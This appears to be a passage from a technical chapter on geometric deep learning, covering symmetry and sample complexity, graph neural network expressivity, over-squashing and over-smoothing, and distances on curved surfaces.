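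They also showed that a factor of |G| is the best possible in the long run, and that it does not overcome the curse of dimensionality. Their bound on the squared error for a Lipschitz target falls as n^(−2/(d+1)), with or without the symmetry. With 12 coordinates, multiplying the data by 64 lowers that bound by only 47 percent.

Bietti and colleagues obtained larger gains from near-symmetries. A row of d points has only d cyclic shifts, but at least 1.7^d permutations are close to a shift, meaning they roughly preserve the displacement between points. Stability to these permutations gives a gain that grows exponentially with d. This supports the blueprint's second prior, stability to deformation, although the permutations resemble a local shuffling of pixels more than a smooth warp. Even with this gain, the rate for non-smooth functions suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

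### Continuous groups lower the dimension

A continuous group has infinitely many members, so it saves data in a different way. An invariant function is constant on each orbit, so the learner needs to learn only how the function varies in the directions that lead from one orbit to another.

At an accuracy of 0.1, a symmetry with three-dimensional orbits cuts the 10¹⁰ grid samples needed in 10 dimensions to 10⁷, which a large project might collect. In 1,000 dimensions, the same symmetry cuts 10^1000 samples to 10^997, which is still far too many to collect. Images are also high-dimensional, so the draft chapter concludes that symmetry alone does not break the curse of dimensionality. That conclusion holds whether the symmetry group has three degrees of freedom or six. The chapter gives the Euclidean group of the plane "at most 6 degrees of freedom", but that group has only three. The affine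 group, which also includes stretches and shears, has six.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved a theorem that covers both kinds of group. The inputs lie on a compact manifold M, a smooth space of finite size such as a sphere or a torus, and the target is invariant and has s square-integrable derivatives. Kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel then has an expected squared error, beyond the noise, of order

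(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(2s/(2s+d)).

Here M/G is the space of orbits, with volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. A finite group divides the volume by |G| and leaves d unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. A continuous group lowers d and so improves the exponent. No other method achieves a better rate for every function in the class.

A known symmetry lowers the dimension of the learning problem by the dimension of the group's orbits, which can be smaller than the dimension of the group itself. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional group, but rotations about the axis through a given point on a globe leave that point in place. The point's orbit is the globe's two-dimensional surface, so the remaining dimension d is 0 and any invariant function on the globe is constant.

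A molecule of four atoms has 12 coordinates, and removing shifts and rotations leaves 6. If the target has 12 derivatives, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 316 times as much data instead of 1,000 times.

In the same framework, invariance to shifts of a 32 by 32 image reduces the data needed by a factor of 1,024 in the long run, and invariance to permutations of a ten-item set reduces it by a factor of 3,628,800. Bietti and colleagues found slow convergence for the full permutation group, so a data set of ordinary size may achieve only a small part of that second reduction.

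### Using a huge group cheaply

Fifty items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, so no program can average over all of them or train on every reordered copy. Jegelka and Tahmasebi's (2025) NeurIPS tutorial, *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, describes several recent methods that avoid having to do either.

One method uses generators, a small set of transformations whose combinations produce the whole group. A function that is invariant to the generators is invariant to the whole group. For 50 items, the 49 swaps of neighbouring positions generate every reordering, and every finite group has a generating set with at most log₂|G| members. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and two colleagues used this in 2025 to find an exactly invariant solution to a kernel-type regression problem. The computing time grows with the cube of log|G|, whereas direct averaging takes time proportional to |G|.

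Another option is to sample transformations from the group. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka proved that data augmentation with about log|G| random transformations gives the full statistical gain in kernel regression and in estimating smooth probability densities. For d items, that means using on the order of d log d reorderings instead of all d! of them. In a toy experiment with a group of about a million sign changes, averaging over 32 random members was enough.

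The sampled average is only approximately invariant. Tahmasebi and Weber showed that exact invariance by averaging requires the whole group, even for polynomials of moderate degree and even if the average can weight group members unequally. For a learner that relies on averaging, approximate symmetry therefore requires exponentially fewer group members than exact symmetry and can save as much data.

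### Fewer samples do not guarantee easy training

All these theorems are about the number of examples needed. Finding a good function may still take an unreasonable amount of computation, even when there is enough data to identify it. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) found in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that symmetry does not remove this difficulty.

In the statistical query model, a learner cannot look at individual examples. It can only ask for the average of a chosen quantity over the data, and it receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this description because each gradient is an average over examples. To learn every invariant yes-or-no function of n bits, a learner in this model needs at least 2^(n−1)τ²/|G| queries, where |G| is the size of the symmetry group.

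A table of connections between 15 nodes has 225 bits. Without symmetry, the bound is about 10⁶⁷τ² queries. Dividing by the 15! ways to renumber the nodes, about 1.3 trillion, still leaves about 10⁵⁵τ². Symmetry makes the problem easy only when few orbits remain. For example, if all permutations of 100 bits are symmetries, the answer depends only on the number of ones, so there are 101 orbits.

The class of all invariant functions is enormous, so Kiani and colleagues also looked at functions that small symmetric networks can compute. Each function in one family is defined by a secret set of numbers. It counts the nodes whose number of connections is in the set and outputs whether the count is odd or even. A graph network can compute this with one round in which nodes collect information from their neighbours, followed by a small ordinary network. But the number of queries needed to learn it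 grows exponentially with a power of the number of nodes. Different secret sets give nearly uncorrelated answers, so a wrong guess provides almost no hint about the right one.

In the experiments, a graph network with more than enough weights could not fit even its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes. A convolutional network fit 500 training examples from another hard family but failed on new ones.

These are worst-case results about functions that the researchers designed to be hard. Kiani and colleagues take them as evidence that real tasks have further structure that makes them learnable. They also give an example where the algorithm is the obstacle. Gradient descent on the squared error cannot efficiently learn certain invariant polynomials with few terms, but a different method can.

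### The cost of a wrong symmetry

Building a symmetry into a model saves no data if the task lacks that symmetry, and it can make the model worse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculated the smallest error such a model can reach, however much data it has.

An invariant classifier gives every input in an orbit the same label. Its best choice is the most common label in that orbit, and it misclassifies every input there that has a different label. Adding up these mistakes over all orbits gives the lowest possible error. For printed digits, a half-turn maps a 6 to a 9. If each digit makes up a tenth of the data, a rotation-invariant classifier misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s combined, so its error is at least 10 percent.

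Wang and colleagues tested this with a network invariant to quarter-turns and reflections, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network.

| Test | Ordinary network, % correct | Invariant network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| All printed digits | 96.6 | 92.5 |
| Printed 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Printed 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 |
| All handwritten digits | 98.2 | 96.2 |
| Handwritten 2 | 98.6 | 91.8 |

The invariant network slightly exceeded the predicted ceiling of 90 percent on printed digits, probably because a 9 in some fonts is not exactly an upside-down 6. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, but with handwriting there is a new problem, because reflections make a 2 look like a 5.

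For regression, the floor follows from the same right-angle argument as the gain. If the data distribution is invariant and h is any invariant predictor, then

E|h − f*|² = E|h − Sf*|² + E|f* − Sf*|².

The last term is the variance of the correct answers within orbits, and no choice of h can reduce it. Wang and colleagues weight each member of an orbit by how often it occurs, so their proof of this lower bound on the error does not assume that all members are equally likely. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends their approach from errors to calibration.

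Enforcing a slightly wrong symmetry can still help when data are scarce. In the earlier linear regression with ten inputs and noise of variance 1, if the part of the target that violates permutation symmetry contributes 0.1 to the variance of the output, then enforcing the symmetry with n examples lowers the estimation error by 9/(n − 11) but adds a constant error of 0.1. The symmetry therefore helps with fewer than 101 examples and hurts with more, because the reduction shrinks as data are added while the constant error remains.

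A built-in symmetry can do harm even when no example contradicts it. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry extrinsic when it maps real inputs to inputs that never occur, as when it turns a 4 upside down. In one test, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirror image never matched a real scene. A network with mirror symmetry had to learn the shades to tell left from right, and it succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary convolutional network.

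### Approximate equivariance

A designer who suspects that a symmetry holds only roughly can build it in only roughly. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, provide a theory for this. They measure equivariance error by the largest change that a transformation g causes in the model's loss f, over all inputs and answers:

ee(f, g) = ‖g·f − f‖∞.

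A model is approximately equivariant if this error is at most ε for every g in the group. It is partially equivariant if the bound holds only for some transformations. For example, a digit reader should tolerate a tilt of 10 degrees but not a half-turn. The tolerated transformations usually do not form a group, just as small warps do not, and the theory does not require them to.

A model allowed more equivariance error can come closer to a target that is not quite symmetric, but it also has more functions to choose from, so its performance on the training data predicts its performance on new data less reliably. Petrache and Trivedi relate the model's equivariance error to the data's and derive conditions under which a given amount of model error is best. Their results support the common intuition that the model's symmetry should match the data's.

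In the linear example, a compromise between exact symmetry and no symmetry can halve the error from the asymmetric part of the target. At 101 examples, both extremes give an error of 0.1. A model that keeps half of the asymmetric part it has fitted misses half of the true one, which adds (½)² × 0.1 = 0.025 to the error, and keeps half of the noise, which adds another 0.025, for a total of 0.05. The best fraction to keep rises towards 1 as the data accumulate, but choosing it requires an estimate of how asymmetric the target is.

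Data can help with that estimate. Jegelka and Tahmasebi describe a test for whether a distribution μ is invariant, based on a distance D between μ and its transformed version g·μ. Finding the transformation with the largest distance can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But if transforming both distributions together does not change D, the average distance over random transformations is at least half the largest one. For any g and a random h, the triangle inequality shows that D(g·μ, μ) is at most D(g·μ, h·μ) + D(h·μ, μ). The first term equals D(h⁻¹g·μ, μ), and h⁻¹g is as random as h. Both terms therefore average to the mean distance, so no distance is more than twice the mean, and a few random transformations are likely to reveal a serious violation.

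A test on the inputs alone checks only the second assumption of the averaging proof. For example, a set of images of 6s and 9s passes the test perfectly if every image also appears rotated by 180 degrees, even though that rotation changes every label.

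## Graph neural networks and distances inside a graph

A graph neural network's results must not depend on how the nodes are numbered. This permutation symmetry alone leaves a linear layer with only two weights, so the network also uses the edges to determine which nodes exchange information.

### Message passing

Each node u has a state h_u, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features, such as the chemical element of an atom. In one round of message passing, every node collects messages from its neighbours N(u) and updates its state:

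h′_u = φ(h_u, ⊕_{v∈N(u)} ψ(h_u, h_v)).

The function ψ computes a message, ⊕ combines the messages by a sum, mean or maximum, and φ computes the new state. Usually ψ and φ are small neural networks, and every node uses the same ones. Suppose the initial states in a water molecule are the atomic numbers, each message is the sender's state, and φ adds the sum of the messages to the old state. The oxygen atom then goes from 8 to 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, and each hydrogen atom from 1 to 1 + 8 = 9. A second round gives 28 for oxygen and 19 for each hydrogen. After k rounds, a node's state depends only on nodes at most k edges away.

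Most graph networks use one of three forms of message.

| Form | Message from v to u | Source of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | c_uv ψ(h_v) | The edges of the graph |
| Attentional | a(h_u, h_v) ψ(h_v) | A learned function of both states |
| General | ψ(h_u, h_v) | None, since the whole message depends on both states |

In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the best-known example of the convolutional form, c_uv is 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u is the number of neighbours of u. The attentional form can reproduce the convolutional one, and the general form can reproduce both. General messages take more memory and are harder to train, so fixed weights often work better when neighbours tend to have the same label. For example, papers that cite each other tend to share a subject. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits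 more than 200 architectures into a single equation, which separates where messages travel from what they contain.

The layer is permutation equivariant because it combines messages symmetrically. Suppose a renumbering π turns node u into node π(u), which keeps its state and its edges. The neighbours of π(u) are the renumbered neighbours of u, and they send the same messages as before, perhaps in a different order. A sum, mean or maximum does not depend on the order, so π(u) gets the same new state that u got under the old numbering. A layer that subtracted the second message from the first would not be equivariant. If the network finally sums the states of all nodes, its output is invariant to renumbering.

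A transformer is the attentional form of graph neural network applied to a complete graph, where every node is a neighbour of every other. Its attention weights work like a learned table of connections. Equal fixed weights would be of little use, because every node would receive the same sum. All inputs with the same number of nodes have the same complete graph, so a transformer processing a molecule has no information about the bonds unless the designer supplies it separately.

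### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

Two graphs are isomorphic if some renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other. In 1968 Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman published a test that can often show that two graphs are not isomorphic. It first colours each node by its features. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour and how many neighbours it has of each colour. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are not isomorphic. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

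For example, suppose one graph is a path of four nodes and another is a star with one centre and three leaves. All nodes start with the same colour. After one round, each node's colour reflects its number of neighbours. The path has two nodes with one neighbour and two with two, while the star has three with one and one with three, so the test distinguishes them. After k rounds, a node's colour describes the tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on to depth k. The tree mover's distance between graphs uses the same trees.

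Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proved that message passing cannot distinguish graphs that the test cannot. Nodes with the same initial colour have the same initial state. If two nodes have the same colour after the next round, their old states and their collections of messages also match, so φ computes the same new state for both. The same argument applies to every later round.

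A network can match the test if its combination step always gives different results for different collections of neighbours. A sum can do this, but a mean or a maximum cannot. Carbon has the code (1, 0) and oxygen has the code (0, 1) in the following table.

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon, one oxygen | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| Two carbons, two oxygens | (2, 2) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
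| Two carbons, one oxygen | (2, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) | (1, 1) |

Xu and colleagues built the graph isomorphism network (GIN) on this principle. It adds (1 + ε) times the node's own state to the sum of its neighbours' states and passes the result through a small neural network. In their experiments, GIN fit its training data almost perfectly, while networks with weaker combination steps often could not. Xu and colleagues also note that networks that use means classify individual nodes well, so not every task requires the ability to distinguish more graphs.

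In the standard example of its failure, the test cannot distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate triangles. All twelve nodes start with the same colour and have two neighbours each, so in every round they all get the same new colour. A message-passing network therefore computes the same six node states for both graphs and gives the same output, however many layers it has and however wide they are.

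The test can fail in the same way on connected molecules. The carbon skeleton of decalin is two six-atom rings that share a bond, and the skeleton of bicyclopentyl is two five-atom rings connected by a bond. Both have ten carbon atoms, and the test colours them identically.

Shortest-path distances distinguish the ring from the triangles. In the ring, each node has two nodes at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. In the triangles, each node has two nodes at distance 1 and no path to the other three, so a network that receives these distances as input can tell the graphs apart.

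Distances do not distinguish all graphs either. Consider a graph whose nodes are the squares of a 4 by 4 chessboard, with two squares connected if a rook can travel between them in one move. Each node has 6 nodes at distance 1 and 9 at distance 2. All 16 nodes of the Shrikhande graph have the same counts, but the two graphs are not isomorphic. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes more powerful networks, based on tests that colour groups of k nodes instead of single nodes. A graph of 1,000 nodes has a billion ordered triples, so these networks quickly come to require a lot of computation.

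### Relative universality

The test identifies the distinctions that message passing loses. In *Universality and invariance*, Peyré (2026) describes which functions message passing can still approximate. He considers graphs with at most N nodes, features from a closed and bounded set, and networks that sum their messages. Two graphs have the same colour counts after L rounds exactly when every network with L rounds gives them the same output. These networks can approximate, to any accuracy, every continuous function that takes equal values on all such pairs. Peyré calls this relative universality. Waïss Azizian and Marc Lelarge had formalized the mechanism earlier, and Floris Geerts and Juan Reutter had developed a broader theory.

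Distinguishing inputs is not enough for such a result. The straight lines y = ax + b can distinguish any two points between 0 and 1, but each line is at least 1/8 away from the parabola y = x² somewhere in that interval. Peyré's proof therefore also relies on being able to run several networks side by side and feed their outputs into a final neural network. This final network can approximate sums and products of its inputs, so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem extends the result to the remaining continuous functions.

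If a network always gives two graphs the same output, its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their correct answers. The ring of six contains no triangles and the other graph contains two, so any message-passing network used to count triangles is wrong by at least 1 on at least one of them.

The theorem does not cover networks of fixed width, mean aggregation or the plain GCN. It also concerns only what a network can represent, so gradient descent may still fail to find the right weights, as with the hard functions of Kiani and colleagues.

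Adding random numbers as node features can make identical nodes distinguishable, including those in the ring and the triangles, but the output is then random and respects the symmetry only on average. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that random features do not give universality over graphs of all sizes at once, which is a separate question from whether a trained network generalizes to larger graphs. If all the networks must obey Lipschitz bounds that do not depend on graph size, they cannot uniformly approximate some bounded graph properties, even on connected graphs in which no node has more than eight neighbours, or on graphs in which no two nodes are more than two steps apart.

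### Three distances between nodes

The shortest path counts the edges on the best route and ignores all other routes. Effective resistance takes the alternatives into account. If every edge is a resistor of one ohm, the resistance R_uv is the voltage between u and v when a current of one ampere enters at u and leaves at v. In matrix form,

R_uv = (e_u − e_v)ᵀ L⁺ (e_u − e_v).

Here e_u is a list with a 1 at node u and zeros elsewhere. L is the graph Laplacian, which has the number of neighbours of each node on the diagonal and −1 for each edge, and L⁺ is its pseudoinverse. When u and v are the ends of separate paths that share no other nodes, Black, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, give a simpler formula:

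R_uv = 1 / (sum of 1/length over all the paths).

One path of two edges has resistance 2, and ten such paths in parallel have resistance 1/(10 × ½) = 0.2. The shortest-path distance is 2 in both cases.

Diffusion distance compares where random walks from two nodes, u and v, are likely to be after t steps. Each walk moves to a random neighbour at every step. In its simplest form, the diffusion distance is the straight-line distance between the two walks' lists of probabilities for being at each node. The usual definition also gives less weight to nodes with many neighbours. The following table uses t = 1. Its last two rows describe a graph with two groups of ten nodes, where every pair within a group is connected and a single edge joins the groups.

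| Pair of nodes | Shortest path | Effective resistance | Diffusion distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of one two-edge path | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ends of ten two-edge paths | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Same group, neither on the connecting edge | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ends of the connecting edge | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The shortest-path distance is the same in the last two rows, but the other distances are larger across the connecting edge than within a group. In the first two rows, walks from both ends have the same chances of reaching each middle node, so the diffusion distance between the ends is zero even though they are different nodes. The diffusion distance for a fixed t is therefore only a pseudometric.

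Effective resistance is also related to the commute time of a random walk, which is the average number of steps from u to v and back. The commute time equals 2|E|R_uv, where |E| is the number of edges. For the one path, it is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For the ten paths, it is 2 × 20 × 0.2, which is also 8, because there are ten times as many edges and one tenth of the resistance.

### Over-squashing

In a binary tree of depth 10, the root needs ten rounds to receive information from the 1,024 leaves. All this information has to fit into one state of fixed size. A state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 1,024 bits, or one per leaf. Alon and Yahav (2020) named this problem over-squashing in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. Over-squashing differs from under-reaching, in which a network has too few rounds for the information to arrive.

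They tested it on trees in which every leaf has a letter and a number. The network must output the letter of the leaf whose number matches the root's. Since the pairing of letters and numbers changes from tree to tree, the root needs information from all the leaves. GCN reached only 70 percent accuracy at depth 4, and at depth 5, with 32 leaves, every network they tried made errors. These errors were on the training examples, so the networks had failed to fit the data. Attentional networks could fit trees one level deeper than GCN and GIN could. Alon and Yahav attribute this to the last round, in which attention can ignore the branch without the answer, so a single vector has to hold information from only half of the leaves.

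Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, turned the idea into a measurable quantity, the derivative of one node's final state with respect to another node's initial features. A derivative near zero means that changes at the distant node have almost no effect. If φ and ψ change by at most α and β times the change in their inputs, then for nodes u and v at distance r,

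|∂h_u^(r) / ∂x_v| ≤ (αβ)^r (Â^r)_uv.

Â is the matrix of edge weights, including an edge from each node to itself, each divided by the square roots of the degrees of the two nodes it connects. The entry (Â^r)_uv is the sum of the weights of all r-step routes from v to u.

Exactly one such route connects a leaf to the root of the depth-10 tree. It passes through nine inner nodes, each with three neighbours, or four counting the node itself, so the entry is 4⁻⁹/√6, about 1.6 in a million. Topping and colleagues give a decay by a factor of 3 per level, which matches the degrees without self-connections.

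This bound covers only part of the problem. If the network sums without dividing by degrees, the corresponding entry is 1 at any depth, so the bound does not shrink even though the 1,024 leaves still have to share one state.

Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, extended the bound to states with p numbers and any number of layers m:

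‖∂h_v^(m) / ∂h_u^(0)‖ ≤ (c w p)^m (S^m)_vu.

The first factor depends on the model's width p, its largest weight w and the steepness c of its nonlinearity. The second depends on the graph, through a matrix S that combines each node's own state with its neighbours' states. A wider network can compensate for a small second factor, but it becomes more sensitive to everything, including nearby nodes, and may overfit. Adding layers generally doesn't help, because over-squashing occurs when the depth is close to the distance between the nodes, and the training gradients can vanish in much deeper networks.

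Di Giovanni and colleagues tested the second factor by having networks copy a label from one node to another. For nodes ten steps apart, the factor is 0.026 on a ring with extra crossing edges, 0.0020 on a plain ring and 0.00014 on a fully connected group of nodes with a path attached. For all four types of network, the task was easiest on the first graph and hardest on the third, as the formula predicts. The distance was the same in all three graphs, so distance alone does not explain this order.

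### Curvature and resistance

Topping and colleagues traced low sensitivity to particular edges. For an edge between nodes with d_i and d_j neighbours, where both numbers are at least 2, their balanced Forman curvature is

Ric(i, j) = 2/d_i + 2/d_j − 2 + terms for triangles and four-node rings on the edge.

The extra terms are never negative, so short detours around an edge raise its curvature. The curvature is 3/2 in a triangle, 0 in a square grid and −2/3 between inner nodes of a binary tree. The edge that connects the two groups of ten has a curvature of 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.6, close to the lower limit of −2.

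They proved that edges with strongly negative curvature cause over-squashing. If an edge at node i has curvature at most −2 + δ, and δ is small enough compared with the degrees, then i has little influence on more than 1/δ nodes two steps away. Its average influence on those nodes after two rounds of message passing is below (αβ)²δ^(1/4). *Revisiting Over-smoothing and Over-squashing Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using a different definition of curvature.

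The fourth root makes this bound weak in practice. With αβ = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only when δ is 0.0001. For a single edge between two fully connected groups, a δ that small requires 40,000 nodes in each group. The theorem also covers only two rounds.

Effective resistance gives a result for any pair of nodes and any number of rounds. For graphs that are not bipartite, Black and colleagues proved that

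‖∂h_u^(r) / ∂x_v‖ ≤ (2αβ)^r (d_max/2) [ (2/d_min)(r + 1 + μ^(r+1)/(1 − μ)) − R_uv ].

Here d_min and d_max are the smaller and larger of the two nodes' degrees, and μ is a number below 1 that depends on how quickly random walks spread through the graph. All else equal, a higher resistance lowers the limit on how much v can influence u.

Di Giovanni and colleagues independently reached a matching result. They measured how much more a node's state depends on its own earlier states than on those of another node, summed over all layers. If every path through the network is equally likely to be active, this difference lies, on average, between two multiples of the resistance. The number of layers has almost no effect on it.

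Low resistance does not guarantee a strong signal, however. In the example with ten two-edge paths, each end node has ten neighbours instead of one, so dividing by the degrees gives each path a tenth of the single path's weight. The total two-round weight is therefore ½ in both graphs, although the resistance is 2 with one path and 0.2 with ten.

*Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) gives a family of graphs in which the resistance between sender and receiver is always 2, while over-squashing gets worse as the graphs grow. This can also happen in a star graph, where any two outer nodes have resistance 2, but with 1,000 outer nodes the centre has to pass on 1,000 messages through one state.

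### Rewiring and distance encodings

One remedy is to rewire the graph, so that messages travel along edges that are not in the data. Adding an edge never increases the resistance between any two nodes. For example, opposite nodes in a ring of 100 are 50 edges apart and have a resistance of 25 between them. Joining them with an edge reduces the distance to 1 and the resistance to 0.96.

Topping and colleagues add edges around the most negatively curved edges in the graph. Black and colleagues add the edges that most reduce the total effective resistance over all pairs of nodes. In their experiments, this worked better than the curvature method and about as well as a method that increases the spectral gap, a measure of how hard it is to cut the graph into two parts. *Mitigating Over-squashing without Rewiring* (2026) keeps the original edges and extends effective resistance to sheaves, which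 attach linear maps to the edges.

Alon and Yahav used a cruder method, connecting every pair of nodes in the last layer only. On QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules, this cut the average error of three network types by 40 to 47 percent without new tuning. They took the improvement as evidence of over-squashing in the original networks. But the modified layer also gives each atom a summary of the whole molecule, which could help for reasons unrelated to over-squashing.

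*Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lets each node receive messages from all nodes within r steps. On Alon and Yahav's trees, raising r by one raised the solvable depth by one.

Every new edge adds computation and weakens the preference for nearby nodes. A complete graph on 10,000 nodes has about 50 million edges, and it doesn't show which nodes were originally neighbours. Di Giovanni and colleagues point out that low sensitivity to distant nodes can be useful when only nearby nodes matter, because it removes redundant information.

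Distance encodings restore that information. Graphormer, a graph transformer from 2021, adds a learned number to each attention score according to the shortest-path distance between the two nodes:

score(u, v) = q_u · k_v / √p + b_d(u,v).

The vectors q_u and k_v come from the two states, p is their dimension, and b has one learned value for each distance. A large b₁ and small values for longer distances make the transformer behave much like local message passing, but training can produce other values. Renumbering the nodes does not change their distances, so the layer remains permutation-equivariant.

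Distances cannot distinguish the ring from the two triangles if they only change the weights in an average of node features. All nodes in both graphs have the same features, so the average is the same whatever the weights. One solution is to give each node features that count the other nodes at each distance, such as (2, 2, 1) for distances 1, 2 and 3 in the ring. Another is to add a node with its own state, as Graphormer does. The share of attention this node receives depends on the other distances, so it differs between the two graphs. Other encodings use effective resistances or the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, which correspond to waves on the graph.

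### Over-smoothing and disputed explanations

Over-smoothing means that node states become more alike as the number of rounds grows. Suppose a ring of four nodes has the values (4, 0, 0, 0), and each round replaces every value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. The values become (4/3, 4/3, 0, 4/3) and then (4/3, 8/9, 8/9, 8/9). The largest difference between two nodes shrinks by a factor of 3 in each round, from 4 to about 0.00007 after ten rounds.

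For years researchers blamed over-smoothing for the poor accuracy of deep graph networks. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, use counterexamples to dispute this and several other common beliefs. They measured smoothness by Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring states. As they added layers, GCN's energy fell sharply and GIN's rose sharply. Doubling all the weights made GCN's energy grow instead, even though rescaling the states makes them no easier or harder to classify. GCN's energy barely changed with depth once they divided it by the overall size of the states.

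They also argue that smoothing can help when it moves the states towards a different point for each class, because the classes become easier to separate even though the total variation falls. Poor accuracy in deep networks can also come from vanishing gradients or overfitting.

*Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2026) compares GCN with networks designed to prevent over-smoothing. One of these, GCNII, mixes part of each node's initial state back in at every layer. The table gives the percentage of nodes that each network classified correctly.

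| Dataset | GCN, 2 layers | GCN, 64 layers | GCNII, 2 layers | GCNII, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 31.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer | 75.5 | 18.1 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 40.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Roman-empire | 41.5 | 14.6 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 25.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |

GCNII avoids the collapse, but adding 62 layers improves its score by at most 1.6 points. Kormann and colleagues suspect that distant nodes contain little useful information for these tasks. They also found no significant gains from remedies for over-squashing. Their results are good evidence about these datasets but cannot show what happens when the answer depends on distant nodes, as in the label-copying tests.

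Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica would drop the word "over-squashing" because it covers two problems. A topological bottleneck is a property of the graph, such as a single edge between two large groups. A computational bottleneck is the large number of messages that repeated rounds of message passing send into one node's state. A large square grid has no such edge, but the number of messages still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the grid's interior, over a million ten-step walks end at each node, and they start from only 121 nodes.

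The resistance between opposite corners of a grid grows only logarithmically with the grid's side, rather than in proportion to it as the paper states. This correction strengthens the paper's example, because the computational bottleneck is then severe even though the resistance stays low.

Rewiring can affect the two bottlenecks in opposite ways. A new edge can widen a topological bottleneck, but with the same number of layers it also adds messages, which worsens the computational one. Deleting messages eases the computational bottleneck but can narrow the topological one, and may cut off distant nodes altogether. Computational bottlenecks also occur over short distances, since a node with thousands of neighbours has one after a single round.

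### Long-range benchmarks

A benchmark can test whether a network uses information from distant nodes only if the correct answers depend on those nodes. Graphs in which neighbours mostly have different labels do not guarantee this, although some researchers have used them on the theory that a network must look further away for similar nodes. In a counterexample by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, every edge connects nodes of different classes, but nodes in one class have a different number of neighbours from nodes in the other, so summing over each node's immediate neighbours once is enough to classify every node.

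Researchers introduced the Long Range Graph Benchmark in 2022 to test whether networks can use information from distant nodes. But a good overall score on such a benchmark does not show that a network uses distant nodes. Bianchi (2026) points out in *Reachability is not enough* that local information and training choices can dominate the scores. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark for graph transformers, *OpenGT*, because it was still unclear which of their design choices worked and when.

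Bianchi measures the distance over which a trained network uses information. He calculates how strongly each input node affects a prediction and finds the smallest radius that contains, say, 90 percent of the total influence. A network with 20 rounds of message passing can have a radius of 20, but after training the radius may be only 3. In his controlled tasks, networks with similar reach differed greatly in how they used distant information, and a network could have a low average error while failing completely on the part of the task that depended on that information.

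Repeated averaging covers distance slowly because it behaves like a random walk, which keeps turning back. After T steps on an ordinary grid or path, a walk is typically about √T edges from its start, so covering 10 edges takes about 100 rounds of averaging and covering 20 takes about 400. Chebyshev filters combine several rounds with positive and negative weights, so the number of rounds needed grows only roughly in proportion to the distance.

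Newer benchmarks, including ECHO, LRIM and City-Networks, aim to make tasks depend more on distant nodes. A more direct check, from Bianchi, is to change the features of relevant distant nodes and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

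## Curved surfaces and hyperbolic space

Distance on a smooth surface is the length of the shortest path along it, while distance in a graph depends on the graph's edges. Researchers bring curved geometry into neural networks in two ways. Sometimes the data already lie on a curved surface, such as temperatures on the globe or blood flow along an artery wall. In other cases, the designer chooses to represent the data as points in a curved space, most often hyperbolic space, because that space seems to suit the data. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

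### Distances along a surface

A Riemannian metric gives the length of every small step on a surface. Formally, it is an inner product on the tangent plane at each point, and it varies smoothly from point to point. On a sphere of radius R, a small step of dφ in latitude and dλ in longitude has length ds, where

ds² = R²(dφ² + cos²φ dλ²).

One degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator and 56 kilometres at a latitude of 60 degrees. A Riemannian metric measures the lengths of small steps, not the distance between points directly. Adding up the steps along a path gives its length, and the length of the shortest path between two points is their geodesic distance.

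Bending a sheet of paper 20 centimetres wide into a half-cylinder is an isometry, because it preserves the length of every path along the paper and therefore all geodesic distances. The two edges stay 20 centimetres apart along the paper, although the straight-line distance between them falls to 12.7 centimetres. No isometry turns the sheet into part of a sphere, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

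An intrinsic filter uses only measurements made within the surface. In its simplest form, it replaces a signal x with a weighted sum:

(k ⋆ x)(p) = ∫ k(d(p, q)) x(q) dq,

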